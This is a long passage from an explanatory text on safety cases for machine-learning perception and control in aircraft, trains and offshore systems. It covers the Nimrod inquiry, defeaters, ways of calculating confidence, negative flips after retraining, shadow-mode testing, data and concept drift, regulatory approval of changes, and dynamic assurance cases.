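An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so switching off a doubtful system is safe only if the flight can continue without it. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their results differed too much, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the crew to fly on and land. Ferreira and colleagues find that such a fallback is hard to design for learned perception, because simple controllers often cannot detect what is around the vehicle without machine learning. Handing control to a person can be dangerous when there is little time to react.

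A collision avoidance system tells pilots to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft comes too close, and it updates its advice about once a second. A wrong instruction can send the aircraft towards the other one, but giving no instruction can also be dangerous. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method that corrects the network's errors instead of raising an alarm.

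The engineers start with a table that lists the correct advice for each combination of conditions, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The table for a full system would need at least 4 gibibytes of memory, but one current flight computer has 512 megabytes. Neural networks can store most of the same information in much less space. After training the networks, the engineers run them on every entry in the table and save the correct answer for each one they get wrong in a smaller table, called the safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses a network only if it finds no entry there.

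| System | Network answers that are correct | Total size with safety net |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal advice | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical advice | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

With the safety net, the system gives the right answer for every entry in the original table. This is much stronger evidence than a test on a sample. Christensen and colleagues argue that it meets EASA's requirement for a bound on generalisation, because every entry has been tested. A less accurate network would need a larger safety net, but the two together would be just as correct.

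The guarantee covers only the listed combinations. Real flights fall between them, and the system then uses the nearest entry, which may not give the best advice. Christensen and colleagues also worked with simplified systems. The horizontal one, for example, assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and they estimate that a full version would be far larger. Matching the table also does not show that its advice is safe.

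The method cannot be used for a camera system that detects runways or people, because no complete table of possible images and correct answers exists. If a monitor rejects the system's output during a landing, the aircraft can abandon the approach and climb away. To try again, it needs another means of navigation or a pilot who can see the runway, and that fallback must be reliable enough for a landing without the camera.

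## How much confidence does the whole argument deserve?

A safety case's conclusion that a risk is low can be wrong, so how far to trust the argument is a separate question from how large the risk is. The loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 shows what can happen when reviewers neglect to ask how far they should trust the argument.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Design decisions since the 1960s had placed fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees, in a bay without fire suppression.

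The Nimrod aircraft already had a safety case, written by BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry report quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. When the ministry signed it off, about 40 per cent of the risks were still open or not properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft XV230. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base did not help write the case, and very few knew it existed.

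The inquiry found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Fuel had leaked during the 1970s and 1980s, but people had come to regard leaks as normal. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nobody can prove this, but finding the hazard did not require unusual insight.

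Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases more generally because their authors argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. Auditors mostly checked the process. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

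Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", make them shorter and have the armed services write them, with a major role for operators and maintainers. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). The advice about operators suits machine-learning components well. For example, track workers could have told a team like SMIRK's that its training images should include people in work clothes.

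Independent assessment can also help, but independence is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and was still flawed. An assessor also needs the skill and time to challenge the substance of the case, and a reason to do so. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend involving outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws.

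### Recording and answering doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, makes this search for flaws part of writing the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording each defeater in the case, along with the response to it. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends counter-cases as a guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

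*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the assessment in three stages. Reviewers first check that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims and the side claim are true. They then look for defeaters, and whoever wrote the safety case must answer each one or show that the remaining doubt poses negligible risk. The reviewers estimate confidence numerically only after these two stages. The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. An obstacle detector will find this standard hard to meet, because it could always credibly encounter an unfamiliar kind of obstacle.

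The following hypothetical example shows how a defeater works. A railway claims that its detector misses at most 1 per cent of people on a line, and the evidence is a test in which the detector found all 299 dummies. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a test measured (here, 299 detections) from what the result means for the system (at most 1 per cent missed on the line). To judge how well the evidence E supports the claim C, they suggest measures such as:

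log [P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false)]

In the earlier calculation for this test, a detector that misses 0.1 per cent of people had a 74 per cent chance of passing, and one that misses 1 per cent had a 5 per cent chance. The first detector is about 15 times as likely to pass, so a pass supports the claim.

A reviewer then points out that all the dummies wore everyday clothes, which is an undercutting defeater. If a tenth of the people on the line wear orange work clothes and the detector misses half of them, it misses about 5 per cent of people overall. But if it misses only 0.1 per cent of people in everyday clothes, it still has a 74 per cent chance of passing, the same as a good detector. The ratio of the two chances is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a pass is no evidence that the detector is the good one.

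The railway could stage another 299 encounters with people in work clothes. If the detector finds them all, the railway has a good answer to the defeater. If it misses many, the result becomes a rebutting defeater, and the railway has to improve the detector or narrow the claim. Either way, a later reviewer can see the doubt in the record and judge how well the railway answered it.

Reviewers can always raise another doubt, or defeater, for instance about wet or dirty work clothes, so the people writing a safety case need to set priorities. Barrett and colleagues suggest considering how much a defeater would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

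### How doubt spreads through an argument

Barrett and colleagues compare numerical confidence with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny, and such predictions have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can express 95 per cent confidence in this one. In a safety case, the prediction might itself be a probability, such as a miss rate, so people can easily confuse it with the confidence in it.

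A little doubt can outweigh the claimed risk. Suppose reviewers are 99 per cent sure that trains miss obstacles at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but believe that the rate is 10⁻⁴ if the argument is wrong. The rate they should expect on average is:

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is 11 times the claimed rate. Adding detectors until the claimed rate fell to 10⁻⁹ would still leave an average rate of about 10⁻⁶, unless the reviewers also became more confident in the argument.

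Doubts about individual claims add up in a similar way. The table gives one assessor's hypothetical degrees of belief in the claims behind the earlier stopping-train example.

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The detector finds people reliably in the tested conditions | 95% |
| The tested conditions represent the line | 90% |
| The computer orders braking in time | 99% |
| The brakes stop the train in time | 99% |
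| These parts cover everything needed to stop | 95% |

If the claims are independent, the assessor can multiply the figures, which gives about 80 per cent confidence that the train will stop as claimed. Adding up the doubts instead (5 + 10 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 22 per cent) leaves at least 78 per cent confidence and does not require independence. The assessor can also use the multiplication to see where more work would help. Raising confidence in the test conditions to 97 per cent adds about six percentage points to the total, while raising confidence in the brakes to 99.9 per cent adds less than one.

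Larger arguments need very high confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to seven parts of a safety case about whether an AI model could help people carry out cyberattacks. To reach 95 per cent confidence overall, they needed 99.3 per cent in each part. They doubt that anyone can justify such figures for judgements about uncertain future events.

Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed these two calculations but no longer recommend them for general use, because the results are very low for large arguments and depend little on how the claims relate to each other. They now choose a formula that suits the relationship between the claims. If two claims cover separate hazards, they average the confidence in each, weighted by the size of the hazard. If two independent methods support the same claim, they multiply the doubts. With 95 per cent confidence from testing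 and 90 per cent from automatic analysis of the code, the remaining doubt is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the combined confidence from the two methods by their confidence in the side claim that the methods are sufficiently different and independent. If confidence in the side claim is 90 per cent, the result is about 89.5 per cent, which is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone. They take this to show that a second method adds little when the side claim is weak. But under their formula, adding the second method reduces confidence, even though the test results would still support the claim if the two methods turned out to be related.

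### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network can represent such relationships. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow shows that one statement affects the probability of another. The assessor supplies the probabilities, and software calculates how evidence about one statement changes the probabilities of the others.

Suppose two test campaigns support a detector, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that both mislead is 1 per cent. But if both used the same labelling guidelines, and there is a 5 per cent chance that an error in those guidelines spoiled both campaigns, the chance rises to about 5.3 per cent. A network with a node for the guidelines accounts for this dependency. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such networks where dependencies matter. People have to build one for each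 case, because a diagram of the safety argument does not normally show that two tests share guidelines.

Dempster-Shafer theory instead separates evidence against a statement from a lack of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain it with a camera looking at a signal light. An assessor might assign a weight of 0.6 to "red", 0.1 to "yellow", 0.2 to "red or yellow" and 0.1 to "any colour". Belief in red is 0.6, the weight that supports red specifically. The plausibility of red is 0.9, because only the 0.1 for yellow counts against it. The gap of 0.3 between the two shows how much the assessor doesn't know, which an ordinary probability of 0.6 would not show.

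Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their weights, discarding contradictory combinations and scaling up the rest. The result can be badly wrong when sources conflict. If one camera gives 0.99 to red and 0.01 to yellow, and another gives 0.99 to green and 0.01 to yellow, yellow is the only colour they share. The rule therefore makes yellow certain, although each camera gave it a weight of only 0.01. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby see their number as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

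### Counterexamples to the calculations

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they modified the inventors' own examples, to make it harder to accuse them of misusing a technique. They found implausible results for nine of the 12. Two of the other three had no worked example they could replicate, and the third had an example they considered unsuitable.

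Some techniques for scoring an argument can give it a high score even when some of its evidence is bad, because the rest is good. In an argument about 21 hazards, one technique gave the top claim a sufficiency score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless. The score fell only to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument as acceptable. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.079 and the technique rejected the argument.

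Another technique gave 89.5 per cent confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85 per cent confident that the list of hazards was complete. With only 0.1 per cent confidence in the list, the result was still 86.4 per cent. A third technique used questions about who had prepared the hazard log, such as whether information on their competence was available. Two engineers known to be incompetent could earn a very high score, because their poor record counts as information.

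Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids these results. A reviewer would not accept a claim with almost no support as true, so the argument would fail the logical check before anyone calculated a number. Their formula also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so overall confidence falls below 0.1 per cent when the assessor has almost no confidence in the list. They consider the regrouping of hazards contrived, because an argument should divide naturally and confidence in each part should change with the division.

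The reply is convincing about claims with almost no support. It helps less with a claim that a reviewer believes with 70 per cent confidence, because the reviewer still has to decide whether that is enough to accept it as true. Regrouping is also a concern for perception, where engineers can divide weather, light and clothing in many ways. Weighting each part by its share of the risk would reduce the problem, but engineers often don't know those shares.

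The two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the numbers as a supplement to logical checks and the search for defeaters. Graydon and Holloway accept that the techniques might have some value, but want proof that they work before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

### Where the doubt lies for a learned component

The team cannot tell from a single confidence figure what to fix. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) applies an existing scheme to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. The scheme is used to identify doubt about the context of a claim, the evidence for it, and the inference from that evidence. The table summarises the paper's analysis, which includes a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

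| Place | Doubt | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Nobody can define exactly which inputs are unfamiliar | Restrict the environment, or require the system to detect all obstacles, human or not |
| Evidence | The description of pedestrians and their surroundings may be incomplete | The same restrictions, and more observations in service |
| Evidence | Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so the monitor's effectiveness is hard to measure | Dedicated tests, including synthetic images |
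| Inference | The properties the team measures may not be those that prevent dangerous failures | Safety analysis based on the model's measured performance |
| Inference | Unfamiliar inputs may cause few of the failures | Experiments on how often they occur and cause errors |

The last doubt matters because detectors also miss people in ordinary scenes. Testing the monitor on more unfamiliar images would not remove that doubt.

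Burton and Herd also rank uncertainties by how hard they are to quantify. A confidence interval can express the uncertainty in a measured miss rate. It is harder to quantify whether the test data are relevant and complete, and hardest to quantify whether the team understands the environment well enough to judge this. The statistical part of an argument therefore depends on assumptions that people have to judge qualitatively.

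Burton and Herd recommend limiting the complexity of the environment while these doubts remain. For a railway, this might mean starting on a fenced line in daylight. Requiring the detector to find all obstacles removes the need to define a person, but the team then has to decide which objects are large enough to count as obstacles.

### Do these methods improve reviewers' judgement?

Graydon and Holloway found only one experiment and one survey that tested any of the 12 techniques on people. In the experiment, 31 master's students rated short arguments on a five-point scale, and Cyra and Górski compared the students' ratings with those from a Dempster-Shafer technique. The ratings typically differed by 0.66 to 1.10 points, depending on the type of argument. When students rated the same argument twice, their two ratings differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points.

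The technique agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with themselves. That is encouraging if the aim is to imitate their judgement, but it does not show that they were right. Cyra and Górski also used the experiment to set the technique's parameters, and Graydon and Holloway found no sign that the result had been checked on separate data.

In the survey, Nair and colleagues showed another technique to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts had seen a presentation, not results from real safety cases, so the survey measured their expectations.

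Barrett and colleagues propose giving part of the reviewers' work to language models. They adapt the Delphi method, in which experts typically make separate estimates, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. In their version, language models act as the experts and estimate the probabilities of the argument's lowest-level claims. Barrett and colleagues argue that this process is repeatable and could be more transparent than asking human experts.

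Repeatability is useful, but a repeatable method can still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable. Several language models may also make the same errors, much as the AI coding agents in the redundancy experiment often failed on the same inputs, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that an estimate is right. Language models may be more useful for suggesting defeaters, because a person can check each suggestion.

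A more direct test would be to plant known flaws in safety cases and count how many of them reviewers find with and without a given method. Graydon and Holloway also suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether acceptable arguments about the same system receive similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last check would be the most convincing, but accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

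## How is the case kept valid when the model or its surroundings change?

Reviewers judge a safety case for one version of a system in the conditions they considered. If a railway later retrains its obstacle detector, or starts running trains at night, the case may no longer match the system or its operating conditions.

### Why retraining is not a patch

Retraining can change every number in a model, so reviewers cannot concentrate their tests on the changed lines, as they can when a programmer corrects a date error in a door controller. The new version may make fewer mistakes overall but still miss obstacles that the old one found.

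Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term "negative flips" for mistakes a new model makes on inputs the old model classified correctly. They compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting values. Each copy classified 78.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but the two differed on 10.4 per cent of them. If each copy was right on half of the images where they differed, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2 per cent of the test images without changing overall accuracy.

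Teaching a model new categories also makes it misclassify some images from the old categories that it used to get right. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, found these errors, called negative flips, on 9.15 per cent of images from the original categories, and their best training method reduced this only to 6.02 per cent. These networks chose among hundreds of categories, so many flips were probably between similar objects, and an obstacle detector might have far fewer. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that an update can also make a model less tolerant of small image changes.

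Suppose a detector finds 990 of 1,000 staged obstacles before retraining and 994 after. The retrained model may have corrected nine of the old misses and introduced five new ones, perhaps all involving people standing at tunnel entrances. Repeating the old tests would reveal those five, but not new misses of obstacles that the tests didn't include.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, warn that letting the old model's good record stand in for some of the new tests gives optimistic predictions, even when the assessor is certain that the new software is better. In a hypothetical example, an assessor thinks the old detector was equally likely to miss 0.1 or 10 per cent of obstacles. The new detector would miss 0.1 per cent in the first case and 2 per cent in the second, so it is at least as good in both. It then finds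 all 100 obstacles in a test. If the assessor starts from beliefs about the old detector, the test practically rules out the 10 per cent case, and the expected miss rate is 0.1 per cent. But a 2 per cent miss rate is much harder to rule out with 100 obstacles, so the correct expectation for the new detector is about 0.34 per cent.

### The safe.trAIn pipeline

Railways traditionally update safety-critical software every few months or years because reassessment takes a long time. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) expect learned components to need more frequent updates. A train may meet something its developers did not anticipate, its surroundings may change, or a new law may require additional tests. The safe.trAIn project therefore designed a pipeline that repeats development and safety work for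 each new version.

The table follows a retrained detector through the main steps, combining the original plan with the results that Zeller and Schnitzer reported later.

| Step | What software can regenerate | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operating conditions and system design | Little | Decide whether the conditions, requirements or design have changed |
| Prepare the data | Many checks on labels, coverage and the split between training and test data | Interpret some results, such as three-dimensional charts of data quality |
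| Train and verify the model | Training curves, performance figures, robustness tests | Choose the model design and judge whether the results are good enough |
| Test the whole system in simulation | Test runs and their results | Choose relevant scenarios and measures |
| Test on the train's hardware | Response times and other results, if engineers can automate the test bench | Set up the sensors and equipment |
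| Test on the railway | Recordings of sensor data and detections | Supervise the runs and investigate errors |
| Update the hazard analysis and safety case | Links between the design, the analysis and the evidence, and part of the documentation | Review hazards and decide whether the argument still holds |
| Assess the case independently | None of the judgement | Decide whether to release the new version |

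After release, the train collects data on unfamiliar situations for the next version.

The pipeline saves work mainly where a computer can repeat a measurement. It cannot produce the evidence that comes from reviews, and Zeller and colleagues consider hazard analysis hardly possible without experts. They also leave open how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system. If the assessor has to start again each time, faster training and testing will not shorten the overall wait by much.

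*Safety Factories* (2025) proposes rebuilding the safety case automatically along with the software. If a claim lacks evidence, the build shows a gap, which the team may tolerate for a while. This is sensible during development, but a railway should not put the new version into service until somebody has closed it.

### What shadow mode can reveal

In shadow mode, a system receives live sensor data but cannot control the vehicle. A driver operates the train as usual while the detector records what it would have reported. Zeller and colleagues plan this stage before any test in which the new model can apply the brakes.

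Engineers can start shadow tests before anyone approves driverless operation. In 2026, a German demonstrator train began test runs between Esslingen and Kirchheim with a qualified driver. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Vehicle Conversion AutomatedTrain*, its obstacle detector can run passively because fitting it did not affect the train's existing authorisation. That detector uses no AI, but a railway could test a machine-learning detector in the same way.

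Shadow mode is good for finding false alarms, dirty lenses and scenes missing from the training data, and it can show how often trains meet obstacles. Measuring misses takes longer. If 100 trains each run 5,000 hours and meet one dangerous obstacle a year, the railway gets 500,000 hours of data on false alarms each year but only 100 encounters for measuring misses. Collecting the 299 encounters needed to support a 1 per cent miss rate would take three years, with no updates and no misses in that time.

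Checking a detector in service also requires knowing what was on the track. If the driver and the detector both miss a person who then steps aside, the recording looks like one of an empty line. Running the old and new models together helps, because engineers can review every scene on which the models disagree. This would expose negative flips in service, where the new model makes an error that the old one did not, but it would not reveal people whom both models miss.

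Engineers also cannot tell exactly what would have happened if the detector had been in control. For example, when a driver brakes early, the camera gets extra time to find the obstacle. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges a similar limit in simulations of what a self-driving car would have done if its human driver had not taken over, since other people might have reacted differently.

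Engineers therefore also need tests in which the system acts. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports that, in trials of automatic train parking, the train recognised obstacles and consistently stopped at least 15 metres away. Those trials tested braking as well as detection, but stopping for a staged obstacle at low speed is weak evidence that a train would stop for a person on a main line.

### Data drift and concept drift

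A model can become unsuitable even if nobody changes it, through data drift (the inputs change) or concept drift (the right answer for the same input changes).

Data drift can make a safety claim false even if the detector performs as well as before in each condition. In the earlier example with three kinds of encounter, suppose the share of people crouching at night doubles and the share standing in daylight falls by the same amount. The overall miss rate then rises from 0.67 to about 1.17 per cent, above a 1 per cent limit. Concept drift would occur if, after an accident, the railway required trains to stop for loose plastic sheeting when its earlier policy was not to stop.

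Offshore, a model might use the closing time of a shutdown valve to predict when the valve needs service. As the field ages, the wells produce more sand and the valves close more slowly than any in the training data, which is called data drift. Fitting a new type of seal could then cause concept drift, where an eight-second closing time that used to be normal now indicates damage.

Engineers can detect much data drift without knowing the correct outputs for new inputs. They compare recent brightness, contrast or closing times with the training data, and out-of-distribution detectors can flag individual unfamiliar inputs. Dong and colleagues suggest continuously re-estimating the main quantities in their reliability model, including how often each kind of input occurs. But if a person detector misses people crouching at night, counts based on its output will understate how often they appear.

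Concept drift is harder to detect because the inputs may look normal. The company has to compare predictions with correct answers, for example from valve inspections. If it has 200 valves that each develop one hidden fault per century, it can check the predictions against only about two faults a year. It would do better to require anyone who changes a seal, or a rule about obstacles, to check first whether a model depends on it.

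The safety case can help determine what to monitor. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive monitoring requirements from the safety argument. The deployment assumptions that developers record when following AMLAS are a good place to start.

### Who has to approve a change?

In European aviation, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. Approved manufacturers can approve their own minor changes, while major ones normally need EASA's approval.

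Under Regulation 402/2013, whoever proposes a safety-related change to a railway system must decide whether it is significant. They consider its novelty and complexity, the consequences of failure, and how easily they could monitor or reverse it. A significant change needs a formal risk assessment and an independent assessor's report. A modified train also needs a new authorisation if the change could reduce its overall level of safety.

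Britain's offshore regulations require the operator to revise the safety case whenever appropriate, and a revision that makes a material change cannot take effect until the competent authority accepts it. The operator must also review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years, even if it has not changed the installation. This gives operators a fixed occasion to look for drift. Approval of a changed aircraft or train begins only when somebody proposes a change, so airlines and railways have to rely on their safety management systems to detect changes in the surroundings.

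Retraining is awkward for all three industries because the size of the change is hard to judge beforehand. Adding fifty images to the training data may alter a model's outputs in unrelated scenes. A cautious company would treat every retraining of a perception component as a major, significant or material change until test results justified a lower classification. It would then have good reason to combine several improvements into one update.

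Working out which parts of the safety case a change affects is still slow. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) found that standards recommend keeping the case up to date without explaining how, and that companies do the work by hand. The automated methods it reviewed flag more parts of the case than a change affects. When a model is retrained, it is reasonable to flag test results, but less so to flag the parts that cover labelling guidelines or the brakes, which retraining does not change.

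### Dynamic assurance cases

In their 2015 paper *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Habli and Pai proposed linking a safety case to operating data. Later work on aircraft taxiing shows what such a link can do during and between journeys.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studies an unmanned aircraft whose neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line. The claim is that the aircraft stays within two metres of the line. A separate probabilistic model calculates how likely the claim is to be true now and over the next two seconds, using the network's estimates, the current image, a check for unfamiliar images and the aircraft's recent movement. If the probability that the aircraft is outside the limit reaches 30 per cent, the claim no longer holds, and the aircraft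 can slow down or stop.

In one simulated test, a network trained only in clear weather was tested under an overcast sky. When the aircraft was more than two metres off the line, the network's own estimate showed this in only 1 per cent of cases, while the probabilistic model detected it in 99 per cent. The probabilistic model also raised a false alarm in 20 per cent of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulator, and the probabilistic model would need its own safety argument.

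Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, deal with slower changes. They are concerned about "practical drift", in which people gradually relax precautions to save time and see no harm result. In their illustrative example, a safeguard that switches off the neural network worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. The operator then delays the switch-off to get aircraft off the runway faster, and the safeguard fails in four of the next ten taxi operations. The updated estimate of its reliability is:

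(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71 per cent

It was 75 per cent before. Together with new data on how often the runway markings are hidden, this raises the estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the risk stays in the same category. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level. An aircraft would still leave the runway only about once in 4,200 such operations, so the operator could go a long time without an accident that reveals the problem.

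However, the calculation weakens the warning because it combines data from before and after the change. The safeguard worked in only six of the ten operations after the change. Ten operations is a very small sample, but the earlier tests were done before the operator altered the safeguard.

### Does a self-updating case weaken independent approval?

If software can rewrite a safety argument after a regulator has accepted it, the operator could end up running a system on grounds that nobody independent has examined. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) records a related objection, that an argument which needs updating after operation must have been invalid from the start. That is sometimes true, in which case it is better to find out. But an argument can also be sound when written and become unsound when the traffic or the weather changes.

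The main proposals do not require the safety argument to be rewritten automatically. Asaadi and colleagues would update the numbers during a journey but change the written argument only at defined points between journeys, because its purpose is to convince people. Denney and Pai compare current risk with a level the authority has already approved, and they expect some changes to need manual attention. In the 2023 scheme, operation stops if the estimated risk rises above the target. None of these approaches allows a model to retrain itself in service, which aviation authorities exclude for now.

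This is a good answer as long as automatic updates can only make operation more restrictive. A train could slow down automatically when confidence falls, but the railway would need approval to raise the speed beyond what the accepted case allows. Denney and Pai also want to use the data to identify precautions that an operator could safely relax, and those decisions most need an independent reviewer. The regulator would also have to approve in advance what the operator measures and which results count as a violation.

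Those measurements can make a detector seem safer than it is. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) raises confidence in a claim while no violations occur and lowers it immediately when one does. Herd and Heinemann tested the method on a traffic-cone detector in a simulator, where every cone's position is known. A train has no such record of the people on the track, so if its detector misses someone and nobody notices, the system records no violation and confidence rises. A railway should therefore count only encounters in which someone has independently established what was there, and should not treat hours without recorded violations as evidence that the detector finds people.
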